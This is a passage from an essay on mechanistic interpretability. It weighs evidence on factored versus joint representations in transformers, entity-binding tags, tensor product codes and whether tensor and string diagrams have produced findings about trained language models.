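The training data came from five random processes running in parallel. Three of them had three hidden states and emitted one of three symbols at each step. The other two simulated a quantum bit and emitted one of four symbols. Their states also take three numbers to describe, two of which can vary, but these numbers aren't ordinary probabilities. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer received only the token's number, with no indication that the data had parts.

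Linear regression recovered the state of every factor from the trained network's activations. This doesn't decide between the hypotheses, since the totals are also linear functions of the joint table. The number of directions does. The researchers counted how many principal components (the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most) accounted for 95 per cent of the variance:

| | Components |
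|---|---|
| Factored prediction | 10 |
| Joint prediction | 135 |
| Transformer before training | about 100 |
| Transformer after training | 11 |

The joint prediction is 135 rather than 242 because many of the products vary very little.

The main models were only 120 numbers wide, too narrow to hold the joint representation, so their result is little evidence of a preference for the factored one. The models 480 numbers wide are better evidence, because they had plenty of room for the joint representation and still ended up close to the factored prediction.

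The researchers also checked whether the factors occupied separate subspaces. They varied one factor's symbols while holding the other four fixed, and counted the components that each factor needed. The five counts added up to 14, while the combined data needed 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were perfectly separate, so the subspaces were nearly but not completely separate.

The split was already present in the embedding matrix, which had about 12 non-negligible singular values. Adding up one vector per symbol would produce this number, because three choices among three symbols take two directions each and two choices among four symbols take three each, giving 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

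The softmax may help explain why the network factors its data. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is a product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The scores that enter a softmax act as logarithms of probabilities, so the network only has to add five separate contributions. Recurrent networks trained on the same data also came closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, although the larger ones matched it less neatly.

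### When the factors are not independent

In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain, so the symbol from one process changed the rules of the next. This correlates the factors, but each token still reveals all five symbols. The updates therefore remain products, and a factored representation loses no information. The trained transformer needed 10 components.

With random noise, multiplying the separate chances for each switch no longer gives the correct chances for their combinations. In the two-switch example, each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a token indicates "up, up", but 20 per cent of tokens are random. The correct chances are then 0.85 for both up and 0.05 for each of the other combinations. Each switch has a 0.1 chance of being down, and multiplying these chances gives 0.01 for both down, a fifth of the correct value. The separate chances omit the fact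 that if one switch is down, the token must have been random and so gives no information about the other switch.

Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1 and 50 per cent of tokens with random ones. At every noise level, the network first compressed its activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it later expanded into further dimensions and predicted better.

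They interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring, even where factoring hurts prediction. The early compression fits that interpretation, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. Tracking each factor separately brings most of the improvement in prediction, and training tends to make the largest improvements first. A 95 per cent threshold can also miss information about correlations if the network stores it in directions with little variance.

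### Tags added to names

The nearest equivalent in ordinary language is keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in.

They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one tag and Bob and Thailand another, and answers by matching tags. A model could add a tag's vector to a name's vector or combine the two in a product. Single numbers show how to tell these apart. Let two names be 2 and 5, and let the tag change from 1 to 3:

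| Name | Sum before → after | Change | Product before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 → 5 | 2 | 2 → 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 → 8 | 2 | 5 → 15 | 10 |

With addition, changing the tag has the same effect on every name. With a product, the effect depends on the name.

The first experiments, on the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, tested whether tags exist. The researchers replaced the activations for "France" with those for a country from another text. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still answered correctly for Bob. Next, they gradually altered the position signals until the two names had traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the tag isn't simply the word's position.

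To test addition, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the second tag and the first. They added this difference to the first item and subtracted it from the second, which should exchange the tags:

| Tags exchanged on | Correct about Alice | Correct about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

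Swapping the tags on both names and countries restored the answers because the pairs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also worked across tasks. In a version with three people, tags estimated from questions about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags and 33 per cent for guessing. But in one question-answering task, the researchers found that the model used a different mechanism, binding the answer directly to the entity.

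This is strong evidence for tags and slightly weaker evidence for pure addition, because adding an average change could also work reasonably well with a product code if the names' vectors have a lot in common. Averaging a product code over many names gives the average name vector times the change in tag.

### Stricter tests of addition

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, avoided most of this problem by computing a difference from one name and applying it to others. They used short family trees, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", along with orderings and other relations. They recorded activations for the same name in two roles, subtracted one set from the other, and used the result to swap the roles of two people in a different text. The models then answered as if those two people had traded places. This worked in most of the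 14 settings and 11 models, which ranged from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested a rival hypothesis, that the activations at "Beth" contain a compound feature meaning "has mother Alice", which a product code could provide. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". A compound feature would have made Daisy Eve's mother. Instead, the models answered that Eve's mother was Alice and, more surprisingly, that her daughter was Carol. Eve had taken over Beth's role in the whole tree, although the activations at the second "Beth" were unchanged.

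Separate parts can look like a product when plotted. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts that give several facts about each of several people or objects. They found a grid in the activations, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation. The entity's index varied along one direction and the relation's index along another, whereas a full tensor product would give each cell its own direction. Two to five dimensions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. An attribute's score was highest in its own cell and fell as the researchers moved its vector away from that cell.

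Dai and colleagues searched for directions that predict the two numbers, so they could have missed an additional product component. Models also use mechanisms other than order-based tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that order information becomes unreliable for items in the middle of a text. For those items, the models rely more on two other mechanisms, called lexical and reflexive.

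### Where product structure appears

Adding tags works when each name has its own token position, but it fails when one vector has to hold several pairs. For example, (f₄ + r₁) + (f₇ + r₂) equals (f₇ + r₁) + (f₄ + r₂), so the sum is the same whichever digit comes first. Smolensky's formula multiplies each filler by its role before adding, which keeps the two orders distinct.

McCoy and colleagues fitted that formula to seven large language models, using the vector at the full stop after a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet". They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave it the formula's approximation in its place. For simple sentences like this one, the decoder always reconstructed the right words. For more complex sentences, the approximations often worked better than the real vectors, perhaps because they were a cleaner version of the same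 code.

A separately trained decoder can't show that the language model itself uses the code. So the team also replaced the internal vectors of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, while it solved problems in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. In one edit, they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model behaved as if it had read the second version.

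These results seem to contradict those of Shai and colleagues because the two groups use ⊗ for different things. Here, the product attaches each word to its role, and a plain sum combines the roles. If the vectors for the subject, verb and object roles are perpendicular and have length one, then in suitable coordinates the formula puts the subject's vector in the first column of a table, the verb's in the second and the object's in the third. This is a factored representation. With the experiment's 80 nouns and 16 verbs, it needs at most 80 + 16 + 80 = 176 vectors, whereas a joint code would need a separate direction for each of up to 102,400 combinations.

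The formula does not explain all the variance, and the remainder could include joint structure, such as interactions between subject and object. Zhang and McCoy found that the formula explained over 90 per cent of the variance in models designed to produce sentence embeddings, but for ordinary language models they report only that the figure exceeded 60 per cent. They also used the formula to calculate how the activations should change when a sentence has a different subject. Making that change had almost exactly the same effect as copying in real activations, so the part the formula captures matters to the models' answers.

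*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* compared a tensor product probe with an ordinary matrix method on a transformer trained on Othello moves. Standard linear probes need 64 × 3 = 192 directions to read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. The tensor product probe instead uses a vector of 52 numbers for each square, a vector of two numbers for each of the three conditions, and a shared map that connects them to the activations. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 57.5 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes. A truncated singular value decomposition of the linear probes, with about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, reached 85 per cent.

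That gap probably overstates the advantage of the product form. The researchers trained the product probe for accuracy, while truncation only keeps the matrix close to the original. The product probe also reads 52 × 2 = 104 directions from the model, compared with 80 for the truncated matrix. The geometry is more persuasive, because about 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were also neighbours on the board, many more than when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on artificial encodings. They don't claim that the model itself stores the board in product form.

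### Verdict: explanatory use

Shai and colleagues generated their main training data from tensor products of smaller processes, so the equations must have come before the measurements. Feng and Steinhardt likewise began with a hypothesis about tags and tested its consequences.

The tensor formalism was used to define the joint hypothesis, to state when factoring loses no information, and to show that the factors remain separate as the text continues. The same argument can be made at similar length in ordinary probability, by multiplying the probabilities of independent states. For the quantum processes, the numbers being multiplied aren't probabilities, but this doesn't make the calculation longer. The measurements used standard principal component analysis.

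Counting components would have given 11, and anyone who knew about the five factors could have matched that to ten. But the count alone couldn't have ruled out joint storage, because both representations follow the same ten changing numbers and so might be expected to have ten components. Working out the joint representation shows that it would spread those numbers over 242 dimensions, with 135 needed for 95 per cent of the variance.

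Feng and Steinhardt, and also Qin and colleagues, found additive codes without using tensor products, though both groups studied how models label words rather than how models track hidden processes. The tensor product was useful here because it made a wrong hypothesis exact enough to reject. This doesn't count as working use, because a table of joint probabilities makes the hypothesis equally exact.

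## Tensor and string diagrams: what drawing the network has found

In the earlier cases, every decisive step was a calculation that someone wrote as a formula or ran as code. With diagrams, one can instead slide shapes along a line, merge them or cut the drawing apart, and each permitted move is a valid algebraic step. If such a move had revealed a mechanism that nobody had noticed in the equations, it would be the clearest example of a discovery that depended on notation.

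### The transformer redrawn

Taylor drew all of GPT-2 as a tensor diagram, then worked through the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues in the same style. In these diagrams, one line represents the position in the text and another represents the 768 numbers of the residual stream. Once the attention patterns are frozen, they are the only shapes on the position line, so a reader can easily see that nothing else in the model moves information between tokens. A virtual attention head is just as easy to spot because it appears as two attention patterns in a row on the position line and two OV circuits on the residual stream line.

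The drawings also make paths easy to count. In a model with two attention layers, the second layer reads the residual stream three times, for its queries, keys and values. Each time it can use either the original text or what the first layer added, which gives 2³ = 8 terms. The direct path and the first layer's output bring the total to ten. Taylor warns that this expansion isn't strictly true, because the second layer's softmax doesn't act on each term separately.

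Taylor then built an induction circuit by hand. Here is the derivation in words, for a short text:

```
position   1    2      3      4    5    6      7
token      the  quick  brown  fox  the  quick  brown
```

1. Start from the K-composition term. Between the query's copy of the text and the key's copy, the feature line passes through four weight matrices and nothing else, so they merge into one shape, which Taylor calls Match.
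2. Match should give a large value when the tokens at its two ends are the same and almost zero otherwise. The simplest such shape is a bare line, the identity.
3. Feed in "brown" from position 7. Following the line through Match to the text gives a list with ones at positions 3 and 7, where "brown" occurs.
4. This list enters the key side of the first layer's attention pattern. If that head always attends to the previous token, the one at position 3 comes out at position 4. The one at position 7 disappears, because there is no position 8 to attend back to it.
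5. The second head therefore attends to position 4 and copies "fox".

The drawing makes the last steps easy to follow, including why the second "brown" causes no trouble. But the matrix version is one line, A X M x₇, where M is Match and x₇ is the vector for the final "brown". Taylor notes that everything in the diagram is a matrix and redraws it as a chain of multiplications.

Taylor checked this by computing the attention pattern for six random vectors repeated three times, and it looked like that of a real induction head. The derivation is right, but the printed code joins the previous-token matrix by the wrong index. It looks for earlier copies of the token after the current one, when it should look for tokens that came after earlier copies of the current one. On a repeating sequence, both searches find the same positions except near the ends, so the plot hardly changes. At the final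 position, which is the one that matters in the fox example, there is no next token, and the code spreads its attention evenly over everything before it. A diagram shows which lines connect to which shapes, but whoever turns it into code still has to keep track of the order of the matrix's indices.

Everything Taylor derived about composition was already in the 2021 article. The hand-built circuit is a new and helpful illustration, but it shows only that such a circuit is possible, since Taylor did not examine a trained model's weights.

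### A drawing of the architecture

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) adapts Penrose's notation to models that people design to be interpretable, and uses it to draw the main components of a trained language model, Steerling-8B. Each diagram translates directly into code, 33 lines in this case. Barbiero reports, among other insights, that Steerling is a residual model, meaning that it adds a correction to something it has already computed.

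Barbiero's argument for drawing is that equations are slow to read and easy to get wrong. The example is

f = Σ_i σ(x_k w_kri) t_krij,

in which the calculation treats each input feature k separately. A reader has to check every index to notice this, whereas in a drawing the line for k runs through to the end without being summed.

These facts about the architecture would be equally true of Steerling before training, when its weights were random, so they can't show what it learned. The same is true of Taylor's drawing of GPT-2. To learn about a trained network from a diagram, one has to fill in the trained weights and calculate something with them.

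Diagrams have been more useful for designing algorithms. Barbiero credits Abbott and Zardini (2025) with using diagrams to derive ways to compute attention with less memory.

### String diagrams

String diagrams are a more general kind of drawing, from a branch of mathematics called category theory. A box is a process and a wire is the kind of thing that goes into or comes out of it. There are two ways to combine boxes:

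```
——[ M ]——[ N ]——      M, then N

——[ M ]——
——[ N ]——             M and N side by side
```

The boxes in a string diagram can represent different kinds of processes, such as functions, probabilities or operations on a quantum computer. If the boxes are linear maps and the wires are vector spaces, the result is a tensor diagram, which is how Dooms and colleagues arrived at their stacked bilinear networks.

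Because of this generality, the same drawing can describe very different models. For example, two wires side by side stand for a joint representation in a tensor diagram but a factored one in an ordinary neural network. Shai and colleagues compared these two possibilities in transformers.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, used string diagrams to compare many kinds of AI model. They call a model compositionally interpretable if its internal parts, as well as its inputs and outputs, have meanings that people understand. Linear models and decision trees qualify, as do causal models, models that represent concepts by properties such as colour and taste, and a language framework called DisCoCirc. The transformer they drew doesn't qualify, because we don't know in advance what an attention head means.

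For models that do qualify, they describe three kinds of explanation. The simplest is that no path connects an input to an output, so the input can't affect it. This doesn't help with a typical neural network, where every input has a path to every output. Another is to replace one box and see what changes. Interpretability researchers already did this to transformers without category theory, for example in the path patching of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

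The third kind, rewriting, comes closest to discovery by diagram. Suppose we know that asking where someone is gives the same answer as naming the place they are in. If Alice is with Bob and Bob is in the garden, we can replace one piece of the diagram after another until only "garden" is left. Each replacement is an equation about the model, so the chain proves what the model will answer, provided someone has first shown that the trained model obeys the equations. Tull and colleagues illustrated rewriting with toy examples and left open how to train models with this kind of structure.

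Two later papers extend the theory. *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (2025) uses string diagrams to define a model's complexity for a particular observer as the sum of the complexities of the boxes in its diagram. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also measure the length of a model's description, and look for ways to redraw the model that shorten this description without changing what the model does.

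The worked example is a toy classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Describing it as one large matrix takes 2,096 bits, while a diagram with separate parts for animal and colour takes 1,824. Removing a wire between the two parts, along with its eight weights, reduces this to 1,744.

Removing the wire is harmless only if those eight weights contribute almost nothing, which one would check by looking at the weights. The framework gives a reason to prefer the shorter drawing and also helps organise existing methods. For example, a method that replaces each part of a model separately will miss any mechanism spread across several parts. Gauderis and colleagues did not apply the framework to a trained network.

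### Is Andrew in the park, or is somebody?

The best candidate for a finding reached through diagrams comes from DisCoCirc, a framework that represents a text as a diagram. People, objects and places are wires, and most other words are boxes that act on them. Training determines what each box does. In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (2024), Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues trained small quantum models of this kind on two toy question-answering datasets and interpreted them by inspecting their quantum states and word embeddings.

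*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) developed an approach that doesn't require looking inside each box. The models read stories in which people move between rooms and pick things up, then answer questions such as "Is Andrew in the park?" One version used quantum circuits simulated on an ordinary computer, and another used neural networks. Both reached roughly 90 to 97 per cent accuracy in training but only 70 to 80 per cent on longer stories.

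To find out why, Duneau cut the diagrams of the trained quantum model into fragments. A fragment might combine a possible answer with one person moving to one place, or with nothing at all. Duneau then changed one detail at a time and measured how similar the results were. The model was sensitive to whether someone had moved and where, but poor at distinguishing who had moved. It also responded to other people entering the room, which should make no difference.

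Duneau concluded that the model had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" This explains its trouble with longer stories, which are more likely to mention other people in the same place. The test results were consistent with this conclusion, since the model tended to be wrong when someone else was there, most often because it answered yes.

This is a real finding about a trained model, and the diagrams determined which fragments Duneau could test. But Duneau reached it by calculating similarities between fragments rather than by rewriting a diagram. Sorting the model's mistakes by who else was in the room would probably have revealed the same problem with no more work.

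The method also depends on how the model was built. Duneau could isolate "Andrew moved to the park" because the model has a separate piece for each word. An ordinary transformer has no such pieces, so most of the work of interpreting it is finding its meaningful parts.

Duneau also used the fragments to check some of the equations that a rewriting explanation would need. One is that when a person moves again, their earlier location should no longer affect the result. The trained model didn't satisfy this well, because earlier locations still had an effect. Duneau found this unsurprising, since the quantum operations are reversible and so can't simply erase information. A proof by rewriting would therefore have started from a false equation, even though the model was built from diagrams.

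### Three works in a survey

*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, the August 2026 survey, divides its subject into seven stages, from splitting text into tokens to interpreting the finished model. It ranks interpretability as the least developed stage after tokenization, where it found no tensor methods at all. It calls Taylor's contribution purely notational and lists three works of more substance:

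- *Bilinear MLPs.* The three-index weight array of Pearce and colleagues, which describes a layer exactly.
- *PolySAE.* A sparse autoencoder whose decoder also includes products of two or three features. This is meant to distinguish a compound concept from two concepts that merely occur together. On GPT-2 small it adds about 3 per cent more parameters.
- *TensorLens.* A way to write the whole transformer, including its MLP layers, as one four-index array that depends on the input text. It acts as an attention map for the entire model.

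The list is short partly because it omits some work, including the bilinear autoencoders that Dooms and Gauderis trained on a language model. But the assessment that tensors mainly contribute description rather than efficiency fits most of the cases so far. All three listed works also rely on tensors as mathematical objects, which don't require diagrams.

The survey is more optimistic about the future of diagrams, calling them "a reasoning tool in its own right". It suggests that asking how a network can be factored, or in what order to contract it, could reveal new mechanisms. The stacked bilinear networks offer some support, because a good contraction order made it possible to calculate with arrays far too large to write down. The survey gives no example of a mechanism found by asking these questions about a diagram.

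### Whether better notation pays off slowly

Defenders of diagrams can reply that it is too early to expect discoveries. Good notation may pay off gradually, as people make fewer mistakes and extend old results to new cases more easily. Derivatives are an example of the second benefit. Taylor points out that one can differentiate a tensor network with respect to one of its tensors by simply deleting that shape from the drawing, however large the network is. (The rule needs each tensor to appear only once, so it takes more care in a transformer, where the same text enters in several places.)

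The history of these diagrams gives this reply some support. According to *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026), Penrose was reportedly drawing them in the late 1950s, but mathematicians formally connected them to category theory only in the 1990s. They spread to fields from circuit design to linguistics mostly in the last two decades, and have also worked well in teaching quantum theory, even in high schools. Taylor's introduction for interpretability researchers is only a few years old.

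Quantum theory is a favourable case, though, because its basic operations are linear and tensor diagrams represent them without extra symbols. Success in teaching is also different from success in research. A benefit that may take fifty years to arrive is hard to argue against, so it would help to know which benefits should appear sooner.

The claim that diagrams help researchers catch errors is the easiest to test. One could give two groups of researchers the same derivations, one group in matrices and the other in diagrams, and plant mistakes such as the swapped factors in Anthropic's composition scores. If the diagram group caught more mistakes in the same time, that would be good evidence for the claim. The test should include turning the result into code, since Taylor's derivation went wrong at that step.

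Easier generalisation is harder to measure, but a successful prediction made from a diagram would be convincing evidence of it. Someone would draw a network, predict from the drawing that some interaction should exist, and write the prediction down before looking at the weights. The interaction would then have to appear in the trained network but not in one with random weights, and removing it would have to change the model's behaviour. One or two such examples would be stronger evidence than redrawing many old results.

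### Verdict: restatement, with one exception

Taylor started from the 2021 equations, while Duneau started from a model that did badly on longer stories. Duneau's paper presents the comparisons between fragments before the error breakdown that confirms them.

Taylor used diagrams to freeze the attention patterns, expand the paths and build the induction circuit. Each step is about as short with matrices, and Elhage and colleagues had already done most of them without diagrams. The diagrams restate earlier work, though some readers will find them clearer.

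Duneau's result is the exception. The diagrams defined the fragments and made it clear why the model failed, so they had explanatory use. Nobody seems to have reached the same result without them, but ordinary error analysis would be an easy substitute, which rules out working use.

Apart from these two cases, work on string diagrams is mostly definitions and toy examples. No one appears to have published a finding about an ordinary trained network that they first reached by rearranging a diagram.
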